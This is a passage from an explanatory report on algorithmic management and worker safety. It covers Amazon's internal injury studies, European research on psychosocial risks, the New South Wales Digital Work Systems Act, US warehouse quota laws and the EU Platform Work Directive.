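| Monitor the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |

Overall adoption differs little between American firms and those in the European countries surveyed, but American firms are far more likely to use software for evaluation and discipline. Stan reports that the OECD attributes this difference to regulation. The OECD's summary of the survey also mentions firms' and workers' attitudes and the role of negotiation between them. Speed targets backed by automated sanctions appear to be common in the United States but rare in the European countries surveyed.

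European estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely depending on what the survey asks. EU-OSHA's survey of workplaces with at least five employees found that between 11% and 15% used digital technologies to manage workers in 2019. The OECD's 79% covers larger workplaces, five years later, and counts any firm that uses even one tool. In *Algorithmic management and AI-based systems as a new form of work organisation*, Martín, Jelenko and colleagues (2025) say that this kind of measure probably overestimates use. They note that 44% of European firms use software to record working time, and that Spanish law requires employers to keep such records. In a 2022 survey of workers in Germany and Spain, at most 6.1% worked under intensive algorithmic management.

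Stan reports that most of the tools in the OECD survey were not AI, although the OECD's summary says only that they are not necessarily AI-powered and gives no percentage. Martín and colleagues note that vendors may hide how their products work, or advertise AI because it sells. An employer that assesses only its AI systems could therefore miss a program that sets workers' pace.

Among managers whose firms used the tools, 27% reported inadequate protection of workers' physical and mental health. That figure does not measure actual harm, and managers may not know about symptoms that workers hide.

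### Amazon's own studies of injuries

The strongest evidence that pressure for speed causes injuries comes from inside Amazon. Early in the pandemic, the company temporarily stopped disciplining workers for being slow and gave them more time off. In 2020 it set up Project Soteria to study why its warehouse workers were getting hurt. The team found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked the company to keep them. Leaders refused because of the possible effect on productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

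The shelves, goods and workstations presumably stayed much the same while discipline for speed stopped, so the physical work alone cannot easily explain the result. Amazon's recorded injury rate also fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020, before rising to 7.6 in 2021. But the pandemic probably changed the workforce, the mix of orders and people's willingness to report an injury. The pause also didn't remove all the pressure on workers, since managers wrote up more of them for behaviour, attendance and safety during it.

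Two years later the team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace for the jobs it had studied. Amazon rejected that proposal too. It asked a second team to audit the finding, and that team suggested that the injuries reflected workers' "frailty". A slower pace could still protect workers who are more easily injured.

In 2021 another team, Project Elderwand, studied back injuries among pickers. It calculated how many times a worker could repeat the task in one shift before the risk increased, and found that pickers regularly exceeded that limit. The team also designed a way to keep them below it. Amazon tested how the change would affect customers and decided not to introduce it.

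Amazon rejected the committee's conclusions and accused its chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, of misleading the public, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says* (2024). The company told the committee that the second team's analysis was the accurate one. It also pointed to a 28% fall in its injury rate between 2019 and 2023.

Amazon had 6.5 injuries per 100 workers in 2023, compared with 5.4 in warehouses with at least 1,000 employees and 4.8 in the whole industry. Amazon compares itself with the large warehouses, but the committee objected that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in them, so the company is largely comparing itself with itself. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the software.

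The committee is not a neutral source. It asked workers to come forward, and injured workers were probably more likely to do so. Amazon handed over only 285 documents in eighteen months, so the committee's staff saw only part of the record. The internal studies are harder to dismiss than the testimony, because Amazon employees wrote them with access to the company's data.

### What the European review found

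Martín and colleagues, from eight national safety institutes, carried out their review in a project called ALMA-AI. They screened more than 600 articles and selected 33 peer-reviewed papers, along with six institutional reports, all from 2022 to 2024. About 62% of these studies concern platform work, in which an app assigns jobs such as deliveries or car rides, and 46% come from Europe.

| Type of study | Number | Typical outcomes |
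|---|---|---|
| Surveys and other quantitative studies of platform work | 9 | Stress, burnout, engagement, meaningfulness of work |
| Interviews and other qualitative studies of platform work | 15 | Time pressure, overload, isolation |
| Quantitative studies of ordinary workplaces | 9 | Workload, autonomy, trust, stress |
| Qualitative studies of ordinary workplaces | 6 | Skills, autonomy, social relations, stress |

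Very few of these studies measured injuries, but most found that algorithmic management made work more demanding and left workers less able to cope, for instance by reducing their autonomy or their time to talk to colleagues.

The main exception is an analysis of EU-OSHA's 2022 survey of 27,250 workers. It combined questions about pace-setting, monitoring, task allocation and similar practices into an index of algorithmic management. Workers who scored higher on this index also tended to score higher on an index of reported health problems.

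Martín and colleagues describe the result as a 16.5% increase in health problems and a 21% increase in psychosocial risks for each one-unit rise in the management index. These percentages are the regression coefficients, 0.165 and 0.210, which give changes in index points. They equal percentage increases only if the indices are scaled in a particular way, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

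The health index also combines accidents with headaches, fatigue, muscle pain, anxiety and infectious diseases. A scheduling program seems unlikely to cause many infections, but a hospital job easily could. The management index also counts devices that monitor heart rate or posture, which an employer may hand out because the work is already dangerous.

Surveys of narrower groups found similar results. Among 5,141 workers in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, those under more intensive algorithmic management reported a heavier workload and more stress. FEPS, a foundation linked to Europe's social democratic parties, found less autonomy, less trust and a heavier workload among Swedish warehouse workers more exposed to algorithmic control. The warehouse study at least compares people within one type of work, though warehouse jobs still vary in how much lifting they involve.

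In a survey of managers at 21,869 European companies, algorithmic management explained only 2.8% of the variation in workplace well-being, measured by absence, motivation, staff retention and relations with managers. Autonomy explained 18.2%, and rewards, such as pay and interesting work, explained almost half. These shares don't fully separate software from autonomy, because some of the software's effect came through its effect on autonomy. Still, how an employer organises and rewards work seems to matter more for well-being than whether it uses software to manage that work.

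### Delivery riders and other platform workers

A tight schedule can make delivery riders ride faster through traffic. In the interview studies that Martín and colleagues reviewed, riders in several countries described the pace set by the app as stressful and exhausting. Chinese riders often said they felt treated like robots. Spanish researchers found that some riders tried to serve as many customers as possible, which could mean very long days.

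A survey of 962 platform workers, most of them in the United States, linked pay set by algorithms to stress about time. Explaining the system to workers did not weaken that link. An experiment gave 1,362 food-delivery riders in China scenarios in which software handled more or less of the customer-complaint process. Giving software a larger role could increase stress, particularly when people reviewed few of the decisions.

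These studies show how riders experience the pressure, but they measure feelings, engagement and commitment to good service. They do not establish how many crashes the apps cause. That would require comparing crash rates per kilometre before and after a change in delivery times, and platforms hold most of the data needed.

Riders may also play down the danger. One study found that delivery workers with poor job alternatives valued the autonomy of platform work more highly and could disregard its risks. Their survey answers could therefore make the work seem safer than it is. Other riders accepted the app's road safety rules as reasonable, and some saw monitoring as protection while they drove.

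### Separating the software from the work

Most of the survey evidence is cross-sectional, meaning that researchers asked about the software and health at the same time, so it is hard to tell which came first. An employer may introduce monitoring at sites where absence is already high, and a worker who feels unwell or resentful may notice the monitoring more. Either could produce a correlation even if the software harmed nobody.

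It is also hard to separate the software's effect on injuries from that of the physical work. Warehouses that use tracking software tend to have heavy goods, long shifts and repetitive tasks, which injured people long before workers carried scanners. Assembly lines and supervisors with stopwatches set a fast pace too, but software can time every worker on every task, all day, at almost no cost.

In one experiment in the review, participants were no less motivated to pursue a goal when an AI system managed them than when a human did. Their motivation depended on how far the manager restricted their choice of what to do, how to do it and when. This suggests that the hazards to assess are the pace and the loss of control, whether a program or a supervisor imposes them.

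Bowdler, Lahti, Jelenko and colleagues (2026), members of the ALMA-AI team, call for studies that follow workers over time and for a standard way to measure how intensively an employer uses such software, in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work*. One questionnaire exists for this, but its creators tested it on platform workers, and some of its questions fit ordinary workplaces poorly.

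Very little research tracks the same people or sites over time. One study surveyed 269 Chinese platform workers in two waves, but it measured trust and engagement, not injuries. Burtch and colleagues followed Amazon warehouses over time and linked minor injuries to a faster pace, but they were studying the arrival of robots. Project Soteria comes closest to a test of the software's disciplinary role. A company with hundreds of warehouses could run a better test by suspending speed-related discipline at randomly chosen sites and comparing injuries.

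The missing studies make it hard to say how large the effect is. They are a weaker reason to doubt that it exists, because the link between rapid repetition and strain injuries does not depend on research into software. If a program makes people repeat a movement more often, with less rest, their risk should rise. It is still unclear how much the software speeds people up, and how much of that increase would have happened under a human supervisor.

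### When the software reduces the strain

Employers can use the same records that identify slow workers to find overloaded ones. Suppose an employer decides that nobody should pick more than 2,700 items in a shift. A picker working at 450 items an hour reaches that limit after six hours, and the software can then assign a job that uses different muscles for the remaining three. Project Elderwand's unused method had a similar purpose.

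Amazon has introduced job rotation at some warehouses. Workers told the Senate committee that managers did not follow it consistently, though one later said that managers had begun to enforce it strictly. Workers also said that rotation often moved people between the jobs with the most musculoskeletal disorders, which gives tired muscles little rest. A rotation program needs information about which parts of the body each job strains, as well as a list of vacant stations.

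Employers can also buy software that monitors fatigue or alertness, one of the 15 uses in the OECD survey. It could prompt a driver or machine operator to take a break before making a mistake. Fewer firms in Europe adopt tools that collect health data than tools that record working time. Workers may reasonably fear that a fatigue alert will be used in a performance review.

Reports of actual benefits come mostly from case studies. Logistics employees in Italy said that new systems had reduced their physical strain, stress and fatigue, partly because the technology did some labour-intensive tasks for them. At an Italian car company, workers had access to information about the whole process and some freedom to organise their tasks, and they reported better communication and fewer conflicts. At a Belgian car company, the system timed each task strictly, and researchers found stress, anxiety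 and a greater risk of accidents and errors. Two companies are too few to establish what caused the difference, but it is consistent with the survey evidence on autonomy.

Scheduling has a mixed record. Platform workers often value being able to choose their hours, but Bowdler and colleagues note that this flexibility frequently comes with new forms of control. They describe the overall evidence for positive effects as limited and largely theoretical.

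Consulting workers seems to help. In the Nordic survey, employees with more influence over company decisions did not report the loss of autonomy and trust that others associated with algorithmic management, and their workload and stress rose less. But they felt less secure in their jobs. Firms that consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways, so the survey alone cannot show that consultation caused the better outcomes.

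The OECD tested consultation more directly in a laboratory experiment at three German manufacturing firms. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, had workers use a simulated management system and then varied its design. Workers, managers and members of the works councils, which represent employees, discussed the options and agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve job quality. Milanez recommends repeating the experiment with more participants, industries and countries. A simulation cannot show whether the agreed design would prevent injuries over months of real shifts.

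## Do general safety duties cover software that allocates work, or must the law name it?

An employer whose software sets an unsafe pace may already be breaking safety law, even where no statute mentions software. The main duties in Britain, Australia and the EU cover work risks from any source. Safe Work Australia, which develops Australia's model safety laws, relied on that breadth when it published guidance on AI in July 2026. New South Wales decided the same year that its Act should name the software. Several American states take a narrower approach, regulating the quotas that warehouse workers must meet.

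The weakness of a general duty is that it leaves the employer to recognise the hazard and judge what is reasonable, and often no inspector checks until someone complains or gets hurt.

### One process for every hazard

Safe Work Australia applies the ordinary risk assessment process to AI. Its guidance is most useful for identifying hazards, because many of its examples concern software that works as intended. If a program takes over routine tasks, the remaining work may be harder and more intense. Workers may spend their days checking a machine's output, which can be dull. Customers may give staff poor ratings for faults in an app that the staff do not control, or become abusive because nobody told them they were dealing with a machine.

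Some of the suggested controls are features of the software. An employer can choose rostering software that warns when a roster is likely to cause fatigue, or a system that lets workers change the pace, switch tasks or pause. These features should be more reliable than a written policy telling managers to watch for tired staff.

An employer must review its controls for a risky software update, and also when the controls are not working, when it finds a new hazard, or when consultation shows that a review is needed. A health and safety representative elected by the workers can also ask for a review, without waiting for an injury, if they reasonably believe that one of these things has happened and the employer has not dealt with it properly.

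Safe Work Australia also says that employers must consult workers and their representatives before introducing technology that may affect health and safety. So far as is reasonably practicable, designers must design products without risks to health and safety, and must tell the businesses that use them about identified hazards. If a supplier updates the model behind an AI agent, the employer can cite this duty when demanding information. However, the guidance doesn't specify how much notice of an update a designer should give.

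Safe Work Australia is not a regulator and cannot enforce its guidance, but the guidance can affect a prosecution. This is because the Australian test of what is reasonably practicable includes what an employer ought to know about a risk. After July 2026, a company would find it harder to argue that it could not have known a pace-setting program might overload people.

### The precedent of psychological health

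General duties can fail even when they clearly apply. The Safety Institute of Australia's *2018 Review of Model WHS Laws* (2018), a submission from a professional body, argued that they work only if managers know they have a duty, can get competent advice and are willing to pay for the solution. It gave the example of psychological health, which Australia's model Act has included in its definition of health since 2011. Employers therefore already had to protect it, but no regulation set out how.

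Marie Boland, who reviewed the model laws in 2018, recommended regulations on psychological health. Boland also wanted governments to take "a fresh look" at the regulations in light of emerging industries, risks and technologies, as quoted in the trade publication Safety Solutions. The model regulations gained specific provisions on psychosocial hazards in 2022, eleven years after the general duty.

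This history suggests that naming a hazard can help, but the hazard here was overload or low control, and the regulations did not have to name the technology causing it. They apply whether an algorithm or a supervisor overloads workers. An Australian state that now names the software is therefore adding to a system that already covers much of the harm.

The American system starts from a weaker position. OSHA issued an ergonomics standard that would have covered repetitive strain in November 2000. Congress repealed it four months later and barred OSHA from issuing a substantially similar one without new legislation. OSHA must therefore usually rely on the general duty clause to act against an unsafe pace of work.

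### New South Wales names the software

The state government proposed the idea in a 2025 bill, which Mondaq's *Use of AI and automation in the workplace to be regulated* describes as the first of its kind in Australian safety law. Parliament passed a revised bill on 12 February 2026, and it received assent six days later. Zhang, Handisurya and Budhwani (2026), in *Australia*, describe the vote as narrow.

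The *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026* defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". The 2025 version also listed software. According to *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, by the law firm Mallesons, legislators removed that word to address concerns that the definition could capture email and messaging systems.

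The definition is still very broad. A spreadsheet that shares out deliveries by formula uses an algorithm, and a robot arm is automation. The breadth is useful because a law limited to AI would miss much of the software that manages workers, but many ordinary businesses will struggle to tell which of their systems count.

The Act then adds a paragraph to section 19, the primary duty of care, requiring a business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. The duty covers any use, including surveillance and a chatbot that exposes staff to abusive customers.

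Section 21A is about allocating work. A business must ensure, again so far as is reasonably practicable, that a digital work system does not put a worker's health and safety at risk through the work it allocates. The text of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) requires the business to consider whether the allocation creates or results in:

- excessive or unreasonable workloads
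- excessive or unreasonable metrics to assess and track workers' performance
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance
- unlawful discriminatory practices or decisions

The business must consider these risks, and it must also prevent harm so far as is reasonably practicable. A warehouse that reviews its picking targets and decides they are reasonable has met the requirement to consider workload, but it may still breach section 21A if the targets are straining people's backs and a slower pace is practicable.

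The wording ties all four risks to the allocation of work. A program that only records keystrokes would fall under the primary duty but probably not under section 21A. An AI agent that draws up the weekly roster falls under both. An agent that answers customers' emails is not allocating work while it does so, but arguably is when it passes the angriest customers to human staff.

### A right to have the system explained

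The most contested part of the Act concerns entry permit holders, who are union officials with permits from the state's Industrial Relations Commission to enter workplaces over suspected safety breaches. *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, from the state regulator, SafeWork NSW, explains that permit holders already have a right to inspect any work system relevant to a suspected breach, including a digital one. The new power lets them require the business to give reasonable assistance in accessing and inspecting a digital system.

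Of all the Act's provisions, this power adds the most to existing law. A visiting official can see that a press has no guard, but can't tell by looking at a warehouse worker's scanner how the program chose the target or what happens when someone misses it. To find out, the official would need someone with a login to show the settings and records.

The upper house added limits to the bill. Permit holders must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. Businesses need not help if doing so would break a state or federal law. SafeWork NSW must consult the public on guidelines about the power before issuing them, and the power cannot start until at least a month after they are published. According to Mallesons, if the guidelines cover only some kinds of workplace, officials cannot use the power anywhere else. A company that refuses to help when it must can be fined up to A$66,770, and an individual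 up to A$13,310.

Most of the Act is not yet in force. The parts that started on assent, listed in SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026*, all concern the guidelines.

| Provision | Effect | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4 | Defines a digital work system | No |
| Section 19(3)(c1) | Extends the primary duty to the use of these systems | No |
| Section 21A | Creates the duty on allocating work | No |
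| Section 118 | Lets permit holders require help with an inspection | No |
| Section 118A | Requires SafeWork NSW to issue guidelines | Yes |

SafeWork NSW is preparing the guidelines in three stages: early talks with selected groups, further talks to develop a draft, and a public consultation of four to six weeks. The new duties, like the inspection power, cannot start until the guidelines are in place, even though the guidelines concern only inspection. That will be at least two months after a draft appears. The opposition coalition has promised to repeal the changes if it wins the next state election, due in March 2027, so the Act could be repealed before an inspector has used it.

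### Unions, employers and lawyers

The government presented the Act as clarifying existing law. The state treasurer told the upper house that the bill would "put beyond doubt" that safety law covers algorithms and online platforms. Sophie Cotsis, the minister who took it through the lower house, said it clarified that managers are responsible for the human impact when they delegate tasks to an algorithm. *Digitisation, not dehumanisation*, a policy commentary in The Policymaker, likewise describes the changes as embedding digital systems in existing duties, in response to regulation's tendency to lag behind disruptive technology.

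Many lawyers consider a specific duty unnecessary because the primary duty already clearly covered new technology. They seem right on the law, and SafeWork NSW itself describes the change to section 19 as a clarification. But an employer can't easily argue both that the duties already existed and that they impose a heavy new burden. The extra work is mainly in identifying which systems the Act covers, documenting the four risks and preparing for inspections.

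Business groups objected most strongly to the inspection power because they feared that union officials could see internal emails, payroll and personnel files, including other workers' personal information. *New Digital Work Systems Laws* (Greenwood, 2026), written for the employers' group Business NSW, lists the expanded rights of permit holders among the Act's main changes. The privacy concern is reasonable, since a system that allocates shifts may also hold medical restrictions and disciplinary records. Three limits partly address this concern: the system must be relevant to a suspected breach, other laws can override the request, and the regulator's guidelines will set the terms. Employers cannot judge the remaining risk until they see the guidelines.

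Employers also complain that "excessive" and "unreasonable" are undefined. Mallesons suggests interpreting them using the existing codes of practice on psychosocial hazards and fatigue. That is sensible, but two warehouses with the same targets could still reach different conclusions.

Unions NSW called the law a landmark victory against unsafe AI-driven rostering and intrusive surveillance. The wider union movement sees access as part of a larger principle. In its submission to the review of the model laws, ACTU (2026), the national council of trade unions, argued that workers and their representatives should be active partners in identifying risks, shaping solutions and holding employers to account. Workers know things that employers don't, such as which target makes people skip the ladder. But a union official may also want the data for a dispute over pay or jobs, so it matters that access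 is limited to suspected safety breaches.

AICD (2025), the institute that represents company directors, raised a different objection. It told the review that differences between jurisdictions create unnecessary cost and complexity, and can make the laws less effective. New South Wales has now created such a difference. The Act partly addresses this objection by requiring the minister to review the Act if the national model laws come to cover substantially the same subject, and to consider, among other things, which version gives workers the higher standard of protection. A separate review must follow after the provisions have been in operation for about a year.

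### What the national review recommended

Safe Work Australia ran the Best Practice Review of the model laws from 2025. Unions asked for stronger rights to consultation and representation, and businesses asked for laws that are simple to understand and based on industry. Safe Work Australia reported that respondents also wanted more attention to digital work and AI.

The final report came out on 19 October 2026. According to the ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026), it calls for a national strategy on AI and emerging technologies that covers workplace surveillance, the allocation and intensity of work, and workers' loss of control over their work. It also recommends stronger consultation rights and better enforcement in general.

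These subjects overlap heavily with the New South Wales list, but the review chose a strategy rather than a separate duty like the one in New South Wales. A strategy can coordinate research, guidance and later changes to the law, but it imposes no duties on employers by itself. The review treated AI as needing national attention beyond the ordinary process, but it did not settle whether the law must name the software.

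An earlier federal inquiry had proposed something between the two, a code of practice that would limit how employers use AI. According to the summary in OHS Reps' *AI and the Future of Work*, employers would have to evaluate their AI models regularly, ensure a person can control them, let affected people challenge decisions, and keep records for regulators. These requirements are more concrete than the Act's instruction to consider four risks. A code is also easier to revise than an Act, which suits technology that changes quickly.

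Safety law may not remain the main way to regulate software that allocates work. Thomsons' *AI at work* reports that in July 2026 Victoria proposed laws on workplace surveillance, with tighter controls on biometric monitoring, emotion recognition and automated decisions that affect workers' rights. The federal government has since announced legislation with mandatory AI protections and a dedicated regulator, and the ACTU supports it in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*. If that regulator also covers AI at work, employers may answer to two authorities for the same rostering program.

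### American laws on warehouse quotas

California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, regulates work quotas whether software or a supervisor sets them, and it does not mention AI. It defines a quota as a requirement to work at a set speed, or to complete a set amount of work in a set time, under threat of disciplinary action. The law applies to employers with at least 100 employees at one warehouse, or 1,000 across warehouses in the state.

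These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to them. The description must state the number of tasks or items, the time allowed and the possible discipline for falling short. A worker who believes a quota has stopped them taking breaks, or made them violate safety rules, can request the description again along with their own work-speed data for the last 90 days. The employer has 21 days to reply.

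A quota is unlawful if it prevents workers from taking their meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including reasonable time to walk there and back) or complying with safety laws. The employer may not discipline workers for missing such a quota, or one that it never disclosed to them. Time spent complying with safety rules counts as productive time.

The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employer disciplines a worker within 90 days of the worker's first request of the year for quota information, or of a complaint about a quota, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to show otherwise. Without this rule, the worker would have to prove the employer's motive, which is hard in a workplace that times everything because almost any worker's records will contain a slow hour that the employer could cite.

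Other states have adapted the model.

| State | In force since | Size threshold (one warehouse / whole state) | Notable addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | June 2023 | 100 / 1,000 | Workers can also get combined speed data for similar colleagues, covering six months |
| Minnesota | August 2023 | 250 / 1,000 | A high injury rate triggers an investigation |
| Washington | July 2024 | 100 / 1,000 | Time for toilet use, walking and safety measures must count towards the quota |

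Oregon's similar law took effect in January 2025. New York added a second law that June, the Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act, which goes beyond disclosure by requiring large warehouse employers to have a qualified person evaluate jobs for the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, and to correct the problems.

Washington's rule on counting time closes a gap in California's version. A picker with a target of 350 items an hour might spend ten minutes walking to the toilet and back. If those ten minutes count as working time, the target for that hour should fall to about 292. If they do not, the picker has to handle an item every 8.6 seconds instead of every 10.3 to catch up. The employer could argue that the quota did not prevent the visit, because the worker went. Washington's rule on how to count the time leaves less room for that argument than California's rule on whether the quota prevented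 the visit. The Washington worker who received a written warning for idle time after several toilet visits in December 2023 would have had a stronger case seven months later, when the state's rule was in force.

Washington also prohibits quotas that expose workers to hazards in breach of the state's safety law. This connects the quota to the general duty, but an inspector still has to prove that the pace was hazardous. Disclosure rules are much easier to enforce, because a complaint that an employer failed to hand over a written quota doesn't require that proof.

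Minnesota investigates when an injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. California asks its Labor Commissioner to consider investigating when the rate is at least 50% above the average. Amazon's national injury rate in 2023 was 35% above the warehouse average, which would meet Minnesota's threshold but not California's. Compared with large warehouses only, it was 20% above average and would meet neither. Both thresholds depend on injuries that employers record themselves.

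Quota laws cover only warehouses, so they don't protect a hospital cleaner or call-centre worker with the same kind of target. They also work best when the quota is a fixed number. Amazon argued that comparing workers with their peers did not amount to a quota, but California's Labor Commissioner rejected that argument when fining the company in 2024. Disclosure would be even harder if a program recalculated each person's target throughout the day, because a written description could be out of date before the worker had read it.

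Attempts to extend the model have had mixed results. The federal Warehouse Worker Protection Act, introduced in the Senate in May 2024, would have applied similar rules nationally and directed OSHA to write an ergonomics standard. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. It will lapse again in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker vetoed a quota bill in March 2025, objecting that legislators had not worked enough with the state agencies that would enforce it.

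California has also tried to regulate the software directly. Its legislature passed SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required notice to workers and human review when employers used automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused and would burden businesses using even harmless tools. Employers made much the same complaint about the definition in New South Wales. A quota law avoids this problem because it starts from what the worker must do, so it doesn't have to define the kind of program involved.

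### Have the newer laws closed the gap?

In *Making algorithmic management safe and healthy for workers* (2023), Aude Cefaliello, Phoebe Moore and Robert Donoghue argue that algorithmic management creates or worsens psychosocial risks, and that neither existing EU safety law nor the AI and platform-work rules then under discussion adequately protected workers from them. The Framework Directive is broad but never uses the word "psychosocial", so much of the protection from these risks depends on how national laws and employers interpret it.

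Australia's 2022 regulations meet part of this criticism without mentioning software, because they require employers to manage named hazards such as overload and low control. The New South Wales Act goes further on two causes of stress, performance metrics and surveillance, and would let someone outside management see how a system applies them. But it provides no measure of when either becomes excessive, so workers and managers can disagree indefinitely about whether monitoring is unreasonable. It also does not require employers to publish their reasoning or have it independently checked.

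The American laws, by contrast, entitle workers to know their quota and see their own records, and give them some protection when they ask for either. This makes an unsafe pace much easier to challenge. But the laws barely address psychosocial risk. A worker who meets every quota while a program watches each movement and chooses each task has no claim under them, even though loss of control is one of the harms researchers most consistently link to this kind of software.

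General safety duties cover software that allocates work, at least in Australia, Britain and the EU, and a long list of named technologies would soon be out of date. But however broad the duty, a safety representative who cannot see the target, the data behind it or the penalty for missing it has little to put before an employer or an inspector. The most useful additions to the law are therefore those that reveal how the software affects workers, such as California's speed records, New York's figures for comparable colleagues, and the assisted inspections that New South Wales has legislated for but not yet started.

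## What do the newer European and international rules on algorithmic management add?

In the European Union, people who find work through an app are gaining rights to learn how its software manages them and to have a person review its most serious decisions. People in conventional warehouse jobs have fewer of these rights, even if software sets their pace. Several laws overlap, and a worker's protection depends on whether a platform organises the work, whether the worker is legally an employee, and whether the software counts as AI.

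### A warehouse picker and a delivery rider

Suppose a warehouse picker's scanner program sets a target of 350 items an hour and flags anyone who falls short. The program follows fixed rules and contains no AI. A second worker delivers meals for a platform whose app sets a time for each delivery. The app also uses machine learning to decide who gets the next job, and it offers fewer jobs to riders who often refuse them.

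The Framework Directive already requires the picker's employer to assess the risks of that pace. The platform has the same duty to the rider only if the rider is its employee, and platforms typically treat riders as freelancers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both workers. Companies must tell people what data they collect about them and why. People also have a right, with exceptions, not to face fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Regulators can enforce this right with large fines. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

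The GDPR does little about the picker's target, however. Aloisi and De Stefano point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026) that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or excessive pressure. The right to refuse automated decisions may not help if a manager reads the program's weekly report before issuing a warning. The European Parliament has criticised the GDPR for protecting individuals without granting collective rights, according to datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*. The picker can ask for their own records, but the GDPR gives a safety representative no right to examine the targets for the whole shift.

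### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, in October 2024. It applies to digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise work that individuals do for customers. These systems do not have to be AI.

The Directive first addresses employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. National law determines which facts count. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite a European Commission estimate that one in five platform workers are wrongly classified as independent contractors.

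Employment status matters for safety because the Directive's safety article covers only workers with an employment relationship. For these workers, the platform must assess the risks of its automated systems, including accidents and psychosocial and ergonomic risks. It must check that the systems' safeguards suit the conditions in which people work, take preventive measures, and consult workers or their representatives. It may not use the systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or otherwise endanger their physical or mental health.

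Suppose the app allows 12 minutes for a four-kilometre delivery, starting when the rider reaches the restaurant. The rider must average 20 kilometres an hour if the food is ready. A four-minute wait for the food leaves eight minutes, so the rider must average 30 kilometres an hour, which is faster than the 25 at which an ordinary e-bike's motor has to cut out. Starting the clock when the rider leaves the restaurant would remove the extra pressure at its source.

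An employer applying the Framework Directive carefully would probably reach the same solution. The Platform Work Directive makes the problem harder to overlook because it requires platforms to assess the software itself. But it doesn't define undue pressure, so platforms and inspectors can disagree about where it starts, as they could about "excessive" workloads in New South Wales.

Penalties for refusing work can also put pressure on workers. Simet and Bacciarelli describe research in a dozen countries in which drivers reported taking rides they thought unsafe because refusing might hurt their ratings. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully cut workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when sick or on strike. A rider who expects to lose shifts has a reason to ride while ill. Low pay adds to the pressure. About 1,000 delivery workers surveyed in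 Paris and Bordeaux earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, so they could only earn more by riding faster or longer.

The Directive's other main protections cover self-employed workers as well as employees:

- The platform must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and which factors those decisions depend on.
- Only a person may decide to suspend an account or end a contract.
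- Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and for a person to review it, and the platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks.
- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, with their representatives taking part.
- The platform may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, or about their private conversations.

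Human review matters because automated suspensions are often wrong. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Texas has no equivalent of the Directive, and the figures rely on workers' own accounts, but they suggest that a reviewer with the authority to reverse a decision would often have reason to do so.

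A genuinely self-employed rider therefore has a right to challenge a suspension but no protection under the Directive's safety article, despite facing the same traffic and the same countdown as an employee.

When a platform uses riders employed by a subcontractor, the company with the ordinary safety duty may be unable to change the app. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, describe this as a structural problem in German food delivery and support a ban on subcontracted labour. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly. The Directive does require countries to give people who work through intermediaries the same level of protection as those who contract with the platform. But direct employment would be simpler to enforce, because the same company would control the software and hold the safety duty.

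### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time. About ten others had finished consulting or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the Directive into effect.

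Other countries had made little progress. At the start of December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Greece's government introduced a bill only in November. According to Newpost's *Νομοσχέδιο Κεραμέως* (2026), the bill would require human oversight of important automated decisions and create a register of people who work through platforms. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026) reports that unions fear some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

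Because of the delay, a rider in Berlin cannot yet rely on the ban on undue pressure in a claim against a platform, since EU law generally does not let someone enforce a directive directly against a private company. The GDPR still protects riders there, as does ordinary German safety law if they are employees. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for missing the deadline on a directive that protects whistleblowers.

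### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act's annex of high-risk uses includes AI systems used in employment to recruit people, make decisions about their working conditions, promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. A system with a narrow procedural role can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk and does not profile people.

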